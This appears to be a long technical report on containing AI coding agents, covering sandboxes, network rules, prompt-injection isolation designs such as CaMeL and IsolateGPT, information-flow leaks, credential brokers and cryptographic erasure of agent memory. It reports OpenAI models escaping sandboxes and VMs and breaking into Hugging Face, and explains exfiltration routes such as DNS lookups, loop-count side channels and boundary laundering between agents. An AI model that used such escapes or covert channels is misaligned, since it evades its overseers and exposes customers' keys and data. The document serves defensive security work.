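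Kata Containers runs containers inside small virtual machines so that developers can keep their usual container tools. It commonly shares host files with the guest through a file server, which gives attackers another program to target.

The user of a microVM still has to trust the processor's virtualization hardware, the hypervisor, the monitor and its emulated devices. Together these are a smaller target than the full set of Linux system calls. Bhardwaj preferred microVMs for OpenAI's agents for this reason, but he said they make an escape substantially harder, not impossible. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings from having its strongest models attack the company's own defences. MicroVMs on the same physical machine also share processor caches, which cooperating programs can use to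 signal to each other.

### What the boundaries cost

*Sandlock* gives approximate start-up times for several tools on a developer's machine, including bubblewrap and Firejail, which start programs inside namespaces.

| Tool | Kernel that receives the code's system calls | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| *Sandlock* | Host's kernel | 6 ms |
| bubblewrap or Firejail | Host's kernel | 30 ms |
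| Docker without administrator rights | Host's kernel | 300 ms |
| gVisor | gVisor | 200 ms |
| Firecracker | Guest kernel | 100 ms |

These figures are rough. The evaluation measured only the developers' own tool and a version of Docker with administrator rights, and the people who made the comparison have a competing product. Still, Firecracker starts faster than Docker in these figures, which suggests that a stronger boundary need not slow startup.

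Start-up time matters more when an agent starts sandboxes often. An agent that runs 30 commands a minute, each in a new sandbox, would spend 9 seconds of that minute waiting if each start took 300 milliseconds, and about 0.2 seconds if each took 6 milliseconds. An agent that keeps one sandbox open for the whole task waits only once, but a malicious command can then leave something behind for the next command to run.

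### Network rules

A microVM with an open network connection can leak the customer's source files as easily as an unprotected process. Developers therefore add an allowlist of the hosts that the code may contact and block connections to all others.

The rule can apply at several levels, and each has a gap. A list of numeric addresses is too coarse when many websites share one address. AWS's *Network architecture* warns in its guidance for coding agents that a list of names the code may look up doesn't help if the code connects straight to a numeric address. A proxy that inspects whole requests is more precise, but it has to decrypt them first. The host name alone doesn't show whether a permitted upload contains a bug report or the customer's files.

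Each permitted service also becomes part of the boundary. GitLab, which runs agents on its software development platform, points out that an agent that takes over a permitted service can use that service's connections. In the coding agent's case, the code runner can contact only the package proxy, but the proxy can contact the internet. A flaw in the proxy is therefore as serious as one in the sandbox, and the proxy needs equally careful review.

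### DNS in AWS's agent sandbox

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a code interpreter that runs agents' code in Firecracker microVMs. AWS originally advertised the interpreter's "Sandbox" network mode as completely isolated from the outside, but the security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that code in this mode could still look up public internet domain names.

The domain name system (DNS) translates names into numeric addresses. If nobody has recently asked for a name, the lookup goes to a server that the name's owner controls. Code can therefore send data out in the name and receive data in the answer, even if it can't open any other connection. Each part of a name can have up to 63 characters, so a single lookup can carry the coding agent's 256-bit key. Leaking 100 megabytes of source files this way would take more than half a million lookups, which someone might notice.

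BeyondTrust reported the problem in September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November, withdrew it the same month, and decided in December to change its documentation instead. When BeyondTrust went public in March 2026, AWS said the system was working as intended, because code in Sandbox mode needs name lookups to reach S3, AWS's storage service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported that the environment still showed network access as disabled during the researchers' tests. AWS closed the channel on 15 April.

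S3 remained reachable, and Sonrai Security's *Global S3* identifies it as another possible channel to the outside. AWS had recommended VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to a private network, to customers who want full control. Gębala, a developer, tested that mode in late April and found that DNS lookups still got out unless the customer added a DNS firewall (*AWS Bedrock AgentCore*). AWS's documentation now describes Sandbox mode more cautiously, as providing limited external access, and an automated AWS compliance rule, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, counts it as not private.

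BeyondTrust praised the microVMs' isolation. The data left through a service that AWS had deliberately kept available, so a stronger virtual machine would not have stopped it.

### What coding agents do by default

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a process sandbox on the developer's own machine. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (November 2026), its standard profile for a project lets commands write inside the project directory, except to Codex's settings and Git's version control records. Commands can read most files that the user can read and have no network access.

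OpenAI allows broad reading because compilers and other tools depend on files all over the machine, so commands can also read configuration files that contain secret keys. The network block prevents them from uploading those keys directly. A user who turns on network access to download a package removes that protection, so restricting reading first would be wise.

Codex sandboxes commands differently on each operating system. It uses Apple's built-in Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, according to *Sandbox*, part of OpenAI's Codex documentation. A year earlier, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reported that it used Landlock and seccomp on Linux. On Windows, Codex runs commands under separate local accounts with reduced rights and controls network access with firewall rules (InfoQ, 2026). Programs that a command starts inherit its restrictions. Codex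 asks the user for approval when it needs to go beyond these restrictions, though the user can turn off both the sandbox and the approval requests.

OpenAI chose this approach over containers and virtual machines because developers' laptops are often so customized that their setups are hard to reproduce elsewhere. The drawback is that the agent works among files that other programs use without checking. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that alters an installed package, which the user's editor later runs outside the sandbox.

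GitLab's agents use a sandbox from Anthropic. It lets them write to the working directory and a temporary directory, blocks them from reading the user's login keys, and checks each network request against a list of domains. If the sandbox can't start, GitLab by default runs the agent without it and logs a warning. Administrators can now make the job fail instead, which is how OpenSSH's server has behaved since release 10.4. Failing is the better default for an agent, because few people read the log of a job that appears to have worked.

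Developers who want a stronger boundary can leave the agent in their normal environment and run only its commands elsewhere. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents prototypes that let the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi run every command in a separate Linux environment, which can reach only the folders and hosts the user permits. One version uses WebAssembly, another uses Apple's container software, and a third uses the virtual machine program QEMU.

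The agent program itself can also have flaws. Rashidi describes two in Claude Code, both since patched, that let a malicious project run code or steal keys before the user had agreed to trust it. At the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest in 2026, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The contest counted only attacks that crossed a security boundary during normal use, so these results did not depend on users having switched off the protections.

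### Whether a good sandbox is enough

The Stack reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandboxes during a test of their hacking abilities and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy that OpenAI let them use.

Some critics concluded that the sandbox was badly set up. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents didn't need the proxy, because people or other agents could have fetched the packages and put them in a read-only location. He also said that high-security tests normally use hardware that passes data in only one direction. On this view, a properly closed sandbox would have contained the models. The blogger Alderson also argues for firmer containment, writing that "Detection is not containment". Keirstead also faulted OpenAI's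 monitoring, so he wasn't arguing that containment makes monitoring unnecessary.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company "should not rely on sandboxing alone" to contain highly capable models. OpenAI has also tightened the sandbox, and now trains its frontier models in restricted environments inside virtual machines, on computers cut off from the internet. It monitors the models' reasoning and actions as well, because it assumes that any of these barriers might fail.

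Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports two results that support monitoring. In September, a model in training used a DNS misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the July incident through its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence, because OpenAI already knew what the system had to find.

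An alert after 15 minutes leaves time to interrupt an attack that takes a day, but it comes far too late to protect the coding agent's key, which could leak in one DNS lookup. The customer would still know from the alert to replace the key. Keeping the key out of the sandbox protects it better than a tighter network rule or a faster alert.

Closing the network completely also takes a lot of work. To do this, OpenAI built a large indexed collection of stored web pages for its models to use, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a report in Greek. An OpenAI security engineer had explained in September that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many different resources. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that disconnecting whole data centres would effectively mean moving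 the research teams into them, and doubted that this was worthwhile for one company acting alone.

OpenAI's change shows that complete disconnection is feasible for training, where stored pages can replace the live internet. As the critics say, this removes the kind of route the models used in July. But OpenAI's models also found ways out of hardened virtual machines, which is a good reason to keep monitoring even a disconnected system. The coding agent can't disconnect completely, because it has to reach its model server and the deployment service. A stricter sandbox can limit its code to fewer services, but the customer still has to secure and monitor those.

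## Separating what the model reads, remembers and calls

Sandboxes limit what an agent's code can reach, but they don't separate the texts the model reads. The coding agent's model receives the customer's instructions, the source files and any web pages as one long sequence, so a sentence in a library's documentation can influence its reply just as the customer's request does. This happens within one process reading its own memory, so page tables and system-call filters don't block it.

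Computers had a similar problem when attackers wrote instructions into a program's data and got the processor to run them. Data execution prevention stops this by marking memory as either writable or executable. Pirch and colleagues point out that language models have no reliable equivalent, because instructions and data both reach them as ordinary text. Developers can train a model to ignore commands in web pages, or put markers around untrusted text, but neither method is guaranteed to work.

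Texts in the same context can also interfere with each other without an attacker. In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) installed a fiction-writing app and a symptom checker in the same agent and told it about fatigue and persistent pain. The agent tried to follow both apps' instructions and mixed a story about a mysterious entity called Fatigue with its medical advice.

### Agents without task isolation

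None of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined deliberately separates one task's context from another's, so the output of one tool can change how the agent uses the next.

To test the consequences, the researchers installed each agent in a virtual machine, restored a clean copy before every attack, and monitored the kernel for signs of success. One user could extract another user's session data from all four agents and tamper with another user's data on three. A malicious skill (an add-on that describes how to do a task) could write to the memory of three agents, but that attack didn't apply to the fourth, IronClaw.

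An attack counted as successful if it worked once in three attempts, so these results don't measure how often it would work. With GPT-5.5, the attempt to steal session data from IronClaw failed within the researchers' token budget, but other models carried out the theft. Using a more resistant model can therefore help, but it doesn't add the missing barrier.

Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs, and each user a separate session store and workspace.

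### IsolateGPT

IsolateGPT applies this idea to whole applications. Each app runs in its own process, with its own language model instance and memory, and a central program called the hub passes messages between apps. Suppose the user asks the agent to email a file from cloud storage:

1. The hub's language model chooses the email app for the job and notes that it will need the storage app.
2. The hub starts the email app's environment. With the user's permission, it passes on the request and any stored data that the app needs.
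3. The email app's model finds that it needs a file. It can't contact the storage app directly, so it asks the hub for a function such as file retrieval. The hub replies with the format that a request must have.
4. The email app sends its request. The hub compares this with its own plan, asks the user for permission, and adds a warning if the request is unexpected.
5. If the user agrees, the hub forwards the request. The reply comes back the same way, again with the user's permission.

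Ordinary code handles the messages, so it won't follow instructions in an email to skip a check. The code can reject a badly formed date or number, but free text can still contain instructions for the next model, so the user has to screen it.

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks against IsolateGPT and against a version without isolation, both using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% got as far as a permission request, each with a warning, so even a user who approved everything would have let through fewer attacks. The tests didn't measure how real users respond to the warnings, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading them.

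Both versions scored the same on the tasks that required apps, but isolation made some requests much slower.

| Type of request | Average time without isolation | Average time with IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One app | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several apps | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Several apps that exchange data | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

IsolateGPT added a delay of under 30% for about three quarters of the requests, but requests that involved several apps took about twice as long on average. The tests started every app's environment from scratch, so regular use should be faster. In a sample of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

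When one app answers another, the hub also hides from the recipient which app the answer came from. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an app designed to find out could still infer this from side-channel information.

A larger gap is that IsolateGPT doesn't protect an app from the text that app processes. If the coding agent is one app, a malicious documentation page and the customer's request still end up in the same context. IsolateGPT can't stop the page from hijacking the agent, though it can stop the hijacked agent from spreading the attack to the mail app.

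### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates trusted and untrusted text within a single task. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to keep untrusted text away from the model that can act and give it to a second model that can't.

Suppose the customer asks the coding agent to summarize bug report 412 and send the summary to a colleague, Maria. The first model, the planner, sees only this request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program:

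```
report  = read_bug(412)
summary = ask_reader("Summarize this", report)
send_message("Maria", summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line:

1. It fetches the report and stores it under the name "report", along with a label that records where the text came from and who may read it. The planner never sees the text.
2. It gives the text to the second model, the reader, which has no tools. The reader returns a summary, and the interpreter gives the summary the same label as the report.
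3. Before it sends the message, it checks the label against a security policy. If Maria may read the report, the message goes out.

Suppose the report contains a hidden command to email the source files to a stranger. The reader may obey it and write something odd in the summary, but the program has no line that emails source files, and the reader can't add one. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity, which means the agent can only take steps from a plan based on trusted information.

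The attacker can still put false statements in the summary. If the plan takes the recipient's address from the report, the attacker can also choose who gets the message. Only the policy check in the third step can prevent that. A sandbox that permits email can't replace this check, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains.

A plan can also contain a dangerous step that the agent should take only in certain circumstances. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It shows that an attacker can display a fake button to make the agent choose such a step. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent this attack, which the researchers call branch steering, because the step was already in the plan.

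### How well CaMeL works

The standard test for such defences is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in office work, Slack, banking and travel. On AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than limiting the available tools, marking untrusted text, or repeating the user's request after that text. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL also had a comparatively modest effect on how many tasks the agent completed.

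A test of newer models used a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each model. When every agent used CaMeL, average attack success across five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of this improvement came from two older models in the group. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL.

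Strong models may still need CaMeL, because the benchmark's attacks may be too weak to fool them. Participants in a large public competition adapted their attacks to the target and succeeded against every frontier model included. The benchmark has little room left to show an improvement for the newest models, so the main argument for using CaMeL with them is its guarantee.

CaMeL also makes agents less capable. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These tests used no data policies, so the loss came from the planning method alone.

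### Tasks that a fixed plan can't handle

Most of the failures occurred because the planner has to fix its program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can read a result and then call another tool if it needs one. A CaMeL agent can do this only if the planner included that call in the program. In some AssetOpsBench tasks, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program that had requested the data kept running without detecting the substitution.

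*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that helps predict such failures. A task is data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data are. Sending a file to a named colleague can be data-independent if the program passes the file along without the planner reading it. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is not, because the right tool calls depend on what the list contains.

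FIDES lets the planner make decisions as it goes. It labels every piece of text as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential. Once the planner reads an untrusted page, everything in its context counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as sending email to outsiders. To avoid this, FIDES replaces an untrusted tool result with a variable name that the planner can pass to other tools. If the planner needs information from the hidden text, a second model without tools can answer in a restricted format, such as yes or no.

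With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, every planner in the comparison, including FIDES, was vulnerable to some attacks, so hiding text was not enough. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner that enforced the same policies, and with OpenAI's o1 it completed 16% more. With the checks off, FIDES's extra steps reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

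It is hard to say whether isolation designs or permission systems are better overall. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test the two against each other on a shared benchmark.

The best choice for the coding agent depends on the stage of the work. During debugging, the agent has to read an error message before it can decide what to change, so a fixed plan would get in the way. It makes more sense to let the agent read freely in a sandbox that has neither the key nor open network access. A release uses the key and takes the same few steps every time, so a fixed plan suits it.

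### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had hidden a command in the database to email the data to an outside address.

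The first two agents handled the text correctly, and their planners never saw it. The coordinator's program then sent the notification agent an instruction, roughly "Send this summary to Julie", followed by the summary itself. The notification agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as a trusted request, so its planner read the hidden command and added a line that emailed the data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It accounted for every attack that still succeeded on the benchmark when each agent used CaMeL separately.

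They also prove that if agents can put the result of any tool into an instruction to another agent, and at least one tool returns untrusted text, then untrusted text shapes an agent's plan for at least one possible user request.

The solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. The first is an instruction, which the interpreter prevents from depending on any tool result. The second contains everything that comes from a tool, stored as named variables that the receiving planner can refer to but not read. With this change, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered the task success rate by a further 3.2 points on average.

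### Revealing a number without sending it

An agent can also leak data without putting it in any message. Suppose the customer asks the coding agent to look up a public page of security advice for each open security bug in a private tracker. The plan contains a loop:

```
n = count_open_security_bugs()
repeat n times:
    fetch(advice_page)
```

If the customer has seven security bugs, the operator of the public website sees seven requests and learns the number. The agent passes the fetch tool only the address of a public page, never the number itself, so an interpreter that checks only what goes into each call would approve all seven.

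This is an implicit flow, in which private data affects which instructions run or how often. In an explicit flow, the program copies the data into a message. Noninterference rules out both, because the website's operator would see something different if n were 8.

A count between 0 and N can carry up to log₂(N + 1) bits, so a count between 0 and 255 carries up to 8. Choosing between two pages is more efficient for long secrets. A program that could read the 256-bit deployment key could reveal it in 256 harmless-looking requests by fetching one page for each 0 and another for each 1.

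The loop is a side channel because the agent is only doing what the customer asked. If an attacker had deliberately added the loop to the plan, it would be a covert channel.

### Tracking implicit flows

To catch the loop, the interpreter has to label the current position in the program as well as the data. When the program enters a loop or branch whose condition depends on private data, the interpreter treats every call inside it as private too. The policy then blocks the fetch because an outsider would see it. CaMeL can do this in simple cases. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus*, it blocks a plan that emails an outsider only if an account balance exceeds a threshold.

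But CaMeL relabels a variable only when the program actually changes it, and this leaves a gap. The following program, adapted from the same source, reveals whether the private number n is above 100:

```
a = True
b = True
if n > 100:  a = False
if a:        b = False
if b:        fetch(advice_page)
```

- If n is 150, the third line sets a to False and labels it private. The fourth line then does nothing, so b is still True and still public. The last line fetches the page.
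- If n is 50, the third line does nothing, so a is still True and public. The fourth line sets b to False, and b is still public. The last line fetches nothing.

In both cases, the interpreter considers b public, although its value depends entirely on n. The website's operator sees a request only if n is above 100. A program can find any number from 0 to 1,023 in ten steps by repeating the test with other thresholds. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s.

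One remedy is to label every variable that either branch could have changed. Another is to stop the program when it tries to change a public variable inside a private branch, but an observer who notices the stop learns something about n, usually one bit. This leak becomes serious if the attacker can make the program run repeatedly. CaMeL's interpreter ran inside an ordinary retry loop that didn't track information, so an attacker could extract a whole secret one bit at a time. Multi-CaMeL avoids this by not retrying failed programs, but it still has the gap with unchanged variables.

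CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some of Python's features make strong guarantees difficult. It recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and a fixed upper limit on every loop. The limit also restricts how much information the number of requests can leak. If a loop can repeat at most 15 times, for example, that number reveals no more than 4 bits.

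The language in *The LLMbda Calculus* labels every value and passes the labels on at every step. Its noninterference guarantee covers the probabilities of what an outsider sees, but not whether the program finishes. A developer can mark an untrusted value as trusted, but only with an explicit command that a reviewer can find. This command doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

### The cost of stricter tracking

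Strict tracking would block the lookups of security advice even though the customer asked for them. The customer could approve the leak, or the plan could always make 50 requests, which hides any count up to 50 but wastes 43 requests when only 7 are needed. If the website offers all its advice in one file, a single download reveals nothing about the count. This is the best solution when available, but whoever writes the plan has to think of it.

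*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks roughly halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. This figure covers all of the checks, so the effect of tracking implicit flows alone isn't known. An agent written in the new language, with tracking always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its checks, and withstood all but two of 1,296 attacks. This suggests that careful design can avoid much of the loss, although the evidence comes from one set of tasks and from the system's own developers. Correct tracking also doesn't ensure that the policy forbids every harmful action, as the two successful attacks show.

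FIDES allows some leaks to keep the agent useful. It doesn't track how secrets affect which steps the agent takes, so it wouldn't catch a leak through the request count. It also has an option to let very short answers, such as yes or no, bypass the policy, though its developers left this off in their tests. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but 256 of them could reveal the key.

Which leaks matter depends on the secret. The customer might not mind if the number of open bugs leaks to a website, but it would be dangerous to let any program that can read the key leak one bit per request.

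### Long-term memory

All of these designs can fail if the agent saves text from one task and loads it into the next. Jing and colleagues describe shared memory as a high-risk surface, citing an attack called Trojan Hippo, in which poisoned memories later cause an agent to leak data. The agent may also create such a memory itself, because many agents replace a context with a summary when it becomes too long. Pirch and colleagues warn that this step can turn an injected instruction into a lasting memory.

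Shared memory can also expose private data by accident. Wu and colleagues gave an agent a medical app and a travel app. A user booked a doctor's appointment and mentioned recent heart surgery, then asked for a flight to Paris. The version without isolation included the heart surgery in the flight booking because the travel app had requested any personal information already on record. The isolated version, IsolateGPT, requested permission before sharing the data. When the user refused, the travel app had to request the necessary details again.

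IsolateGPT keeps a separate memory for each app, but its hub also keeps a record of everything the user has done. An agent that serves several people also needs to keep their memories separate. The controlling program should choose the memory store from the user's verified login, before the model sees any notes. Instructing the model not to reveal other people's notes is much weaker, because the notes are already in its context. Separate stores don't remove old notes, which requires deletion and encryption. Separate contexts may also still affect each other's response times on a shared model server.

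Even the memory an agent keeps for one person can mix trusted and untrusted text. Each note therefore needs to keep its trust label, so that something the agent learned from a web page is still treated as untrusted a month later. In a CaMeL-style agent, the planner shouldn't read untrusted notes. Peters-Gill and colleagues make the same point about conversation history, which may contain results derived from untrusted data.

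The drawback is that the agent learns less from experience. If the coding agent reads on a public forum that a certain library version breaks the build, sharing a note about it would help every developer on the project. But sharing would also help an attacker who had posted a false warning to steer them towards a compromised version. The team can keep a common store for such lessons and have a person approve each note before it goes in. That is practical for a few notes a week, but probably not for everything the agent remembers.

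## Withholding keys, destroying keys and encrypting memory

A program can leak only what it can read, so the safest place for the coding agent's deployment key is outside every process that runs generated code or handles the model's text. The key holder in the five-process design is a credential broker, a program that uses a secret on behalf of others without revealing it to them.

The agent has to read the customer's files and its own notes to do its work, so they can't be withheld from it. The customer can instead encrypt them and later destroy the key, or run the agent on hardware that encrypts its memory.

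### Credential brokers

The coding agent's broker accepts a release request only if a person has approved that build. It then signs the request with the key and sends it to the deployment service, which verifies the signature. No message contains the key, so a prompt injection can't make the model repeat it.

Many services require the secret itself, such as a password, in each request. For these services, the agent sends its request without the secret, and the broker adds it before forwarding the request. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends secret injection instead of sharing secrets with the agent, for instance through environment variables. The broker must add the secret only to requests for the right service. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could send a request to the attacker's server, and the broker would include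 the secret. The broker should also remove the secret from replies, since some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages.

A broker doesn't protect other copies of the secret. NVIDIA points out that developers' machines often hold access tokens in configuration files, even inside the current project folder. The customer has to find and remove these tokens before the agent starts.

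A common alternative is to give the agent a short-lived token, a credential with limited rights. Suppose the token is 256 bits long and expires after two minutes. A covert channel that carries one bit per second can leak only 120 bits in that time, which leaves 136 bits, too many to guess. But any channel faster than about 2.1 bits per second can leak the whole token before it expires, and a single DNS lookup can carry it all at once. The attacker can then use the token from another computer for whatever time remains. With a broker, the attacker has to keep control of the agent and can make only the requests that the broker accepts.

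A broker with human approval suits the coding agent's releases, because they are few and each one matters. A read-only token is more practical for downloading packages, because the broker would otherwise have to handle every download. The two methods can also be combined by having the broker issue the tokens, since some program has to hold the long-lived secret needed to issue them.

The broker still has to compute with the key. If it shares a processor with a co-tenant, the co-tenant may be able to infer the key from the broker's effects on shared caches. A customer who worries about this can put the broker on a separate machine or use a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs requests internally.

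### Erasing data by destroying its key

Deleting a file usually removes its name from the directory and leaves its contents on the disk until something overwrites them. Shands and Talcott (2021), in *Intentional Forgetting*, describe this as a general consequence of building computers in layers. A program behaves as if a variable or file no longer exists, while the layer below still holds the bits. Programmers normally have no way to specify in advance which data that lower layer will have to erase.

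Cryptographic erasure avoids the need to find and overwrite those bits. The program generates a random key k for a record m and stores only the encrypted version,

c = Enc(k, m).

It destroys k to delete the record. Anyone who still has c would need to guess a 256-bit key, which isn't feasible. The record is gone if no copy of k and no unencrypted copy of m remains anywhere. Copies of c can remain, so this method also works for backups that the operator can't change.

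Suppose the coding agent stores 10,000 records of 1 MB each, or 10 GB in total. If each record is encrypted with its own 32-byte key, the keys take up 320 kB, and deleting a record means destroying 32 bytes instead of overwriting 1 MB.

Destroying even 32 bytes takes some care, because a solid-state drive often writes changed data to a new location and leaves the old version in place for a while. It is better to encrypt the table of keys under a master key inside a hardware security module. To delete one record, the program removes its key from the table, encrypts the other 9,999 keys under a new master key, and has the module destroy the old master key. Old copies of the table are then unreadable too. Each deletion rewrites 320 kB, far less than 10 GB.

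Keys can also cover different amounts of data. Self-encrypting drives, which Shands and Talcott mention, erase all their data by deleting one key. This is convenient when a customer returns a rented machine, but it can't remove one person's data while keeping everyone else's.

### Key chains

Some data should become unreadable with age, such as the agent's old activity logs. A key chain does this with very little storage. It uses a hash function H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Each day, the program computes

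k(t+1) = H(k(t))

and then destroys k(t). It encrypts each day's log under that day's key.

If an attacker steals k(10), the current key on day 10, they can't get k(9) from it because that would require reversing H. The logs from days 1 to 9 therefore stay secret. But the attacker can compute k(11) and every later key just as the program does. To recover from a theft, the program has to mix in a fresh random value that the attacker can't see. Replacing the key doesn't help while the attacker still controls the machine.

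A forgotten backup of an early key undoes the protection, since anyone who has k(1) can compute all the keys after it. The chain also stops the agent from reading its own notes from last week unless it encrypts them again under today's key, and then a thief who steals that key can read them too. A chain erases strictly by age, so it can't remove a single message from the middle of the agent's memory. That requires separate keys, or a more flexible way to generate them.

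### Copies that survive

Even after the program has destroyed every copy of the key, the plaintext may survive in several places:

- RAM. Any process that read the record had it in memory, and may have made more copies than its programmer knows about.
- Swap space. The pages that the kernel moves to disk may contain decrypted text or keys.
- Logs. The controlling program may record whole prompts and tool results to help developers find errors.
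- Backups. An older backup may contain the key table or the text from before the program encrypted it.
- Summaries and other derived notes. The model may have copied the record's contents into text that the program encrypted under a different key.
- The KV cache. This store of a language model's intermediate results spares the model from processing the same text again, and it can outlast the record that the text came from.

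Text embeddings belong with the derived notes. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning so that an agent can search its memory, and an attacker can often reconstruct much of the text from it.

In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) tested deletion in mem0, an open-source memory system for agents. They gave it six messages, two of which contained secrets such as a door code, and mem0 wrote 11 memories. They searched for memories about those secrets and deleted the three they found. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files. One reason is that mem0's delete function writes the deleted memory's text to a history database.

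### Erasing what the model wrote

Suppose a developer tells the coding agent about an unannounced product. The agent mentions it in a summary and later uses the summary to write a project overview. Destroying the key to the original message leaves the summary and the overview readable.

Ameur and colleagues designed a system called LinEra to solve this. It makes the key of each derived memory depend on the keys of the texts behind it, which they call its parents. Every item has a public random tag t, and the system has one secret state S. A function F computes a different value from S for each tag. An original message has the key

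k = F(S, t),

and a memory derived from m parents has the key

k = HKDF(k₁, …, kₘ, F(S, t)),

where HKDF is a standard function for turning secrets into new keys. If one parent's key becomes unavailable, nobody can compute the key of the derived memory, or of anything derived from that memory in turn. The system doesn't need to find the descendants to erase them.

To erase a message, LinEra has to change S so that it still works for every tag except one. Cryptographers call a function that allows this a puncturable pseudorandom function. LinEra's version arranges secret values, called seeds, in a tree. It hashes the first seed in two different ways to get two child seeds, called 0 and 1, then hashes each of these in the same two ways, and so on, with one level for each binary digit of the tag.

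With three-digit tags, the tree has eight keys at the bottom. To erase the key for tag 010, the system keeps the seeds 1, 00 and 011, and destroys the seeds on the path to 010, including the starting seed. Seed 1 still generates four keys, 00 generates two, and 011 is a key itself, so the system keeps all seven keys other than 010. LinEra uses 32-digit tags, so each deletion adds at most 32 seeds of 40 bytes each, or about 1.3 kB. No copy of the old version of S can remain, because a backup would make everything readable again.

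The system also has to track each memory's parents. LinEra's strict rule counts everything in the model's context when it wrote the memory as a parent, whether or not the model used it. Ameur and colleagues prove that, if the original messages are independent of each other, the memories left after a deletion reveal nothing about the deleted message. This resembles noninterference, since the remaining memories depend only on the other messages and the model. The guarantee doesn't help if the developer also mentioned the product in another message.

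### How well LinEra works

To test LinEra, the researchers used ten very long two-person conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark. They inserted 71 messages containing secrets, such as an apartment's door code and the name of its manager, and had a seven-billion-parameter model write the agent's memory. Then they deleted the 71 messages and gave a simulated attacker every file and the current keys.

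| Deletion method | Secrets that still leaked, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Delete the record | 70 |
| Destroy a separate key for each record | 67 |
| Destroy a shared key for five sessions and re-encrypt the rest | 67 |
| LinEra, counting only the three most similar texts as parents | 13 |
| LinEra, counting everything in the context as a parent | 0 |

The test counted a secret as leaked even if the attacker found only a memory that mentioned its topic, such as "door code". All 13 leaks in the fourth row were of this kind. But with separate keys, the attacker could read the exact secret in 60 of the 67 cases, because the model had copied it into a summary or a list of facts.

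The strict rule also erases a lot of harmless text. If a user deletes a random share p of all messages, a memory based on f messages survives with probability about (1 − p)ᶠ. When p is 1%, a memory based on 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one based on 180 has only a 16% chance. In the test, the model read earlier summaries while summarizing whole sessions, so the average memory depended on about 180 messages. Deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the memories. A second version wrote memories from four messages at a time and lost only 3.8% of them.

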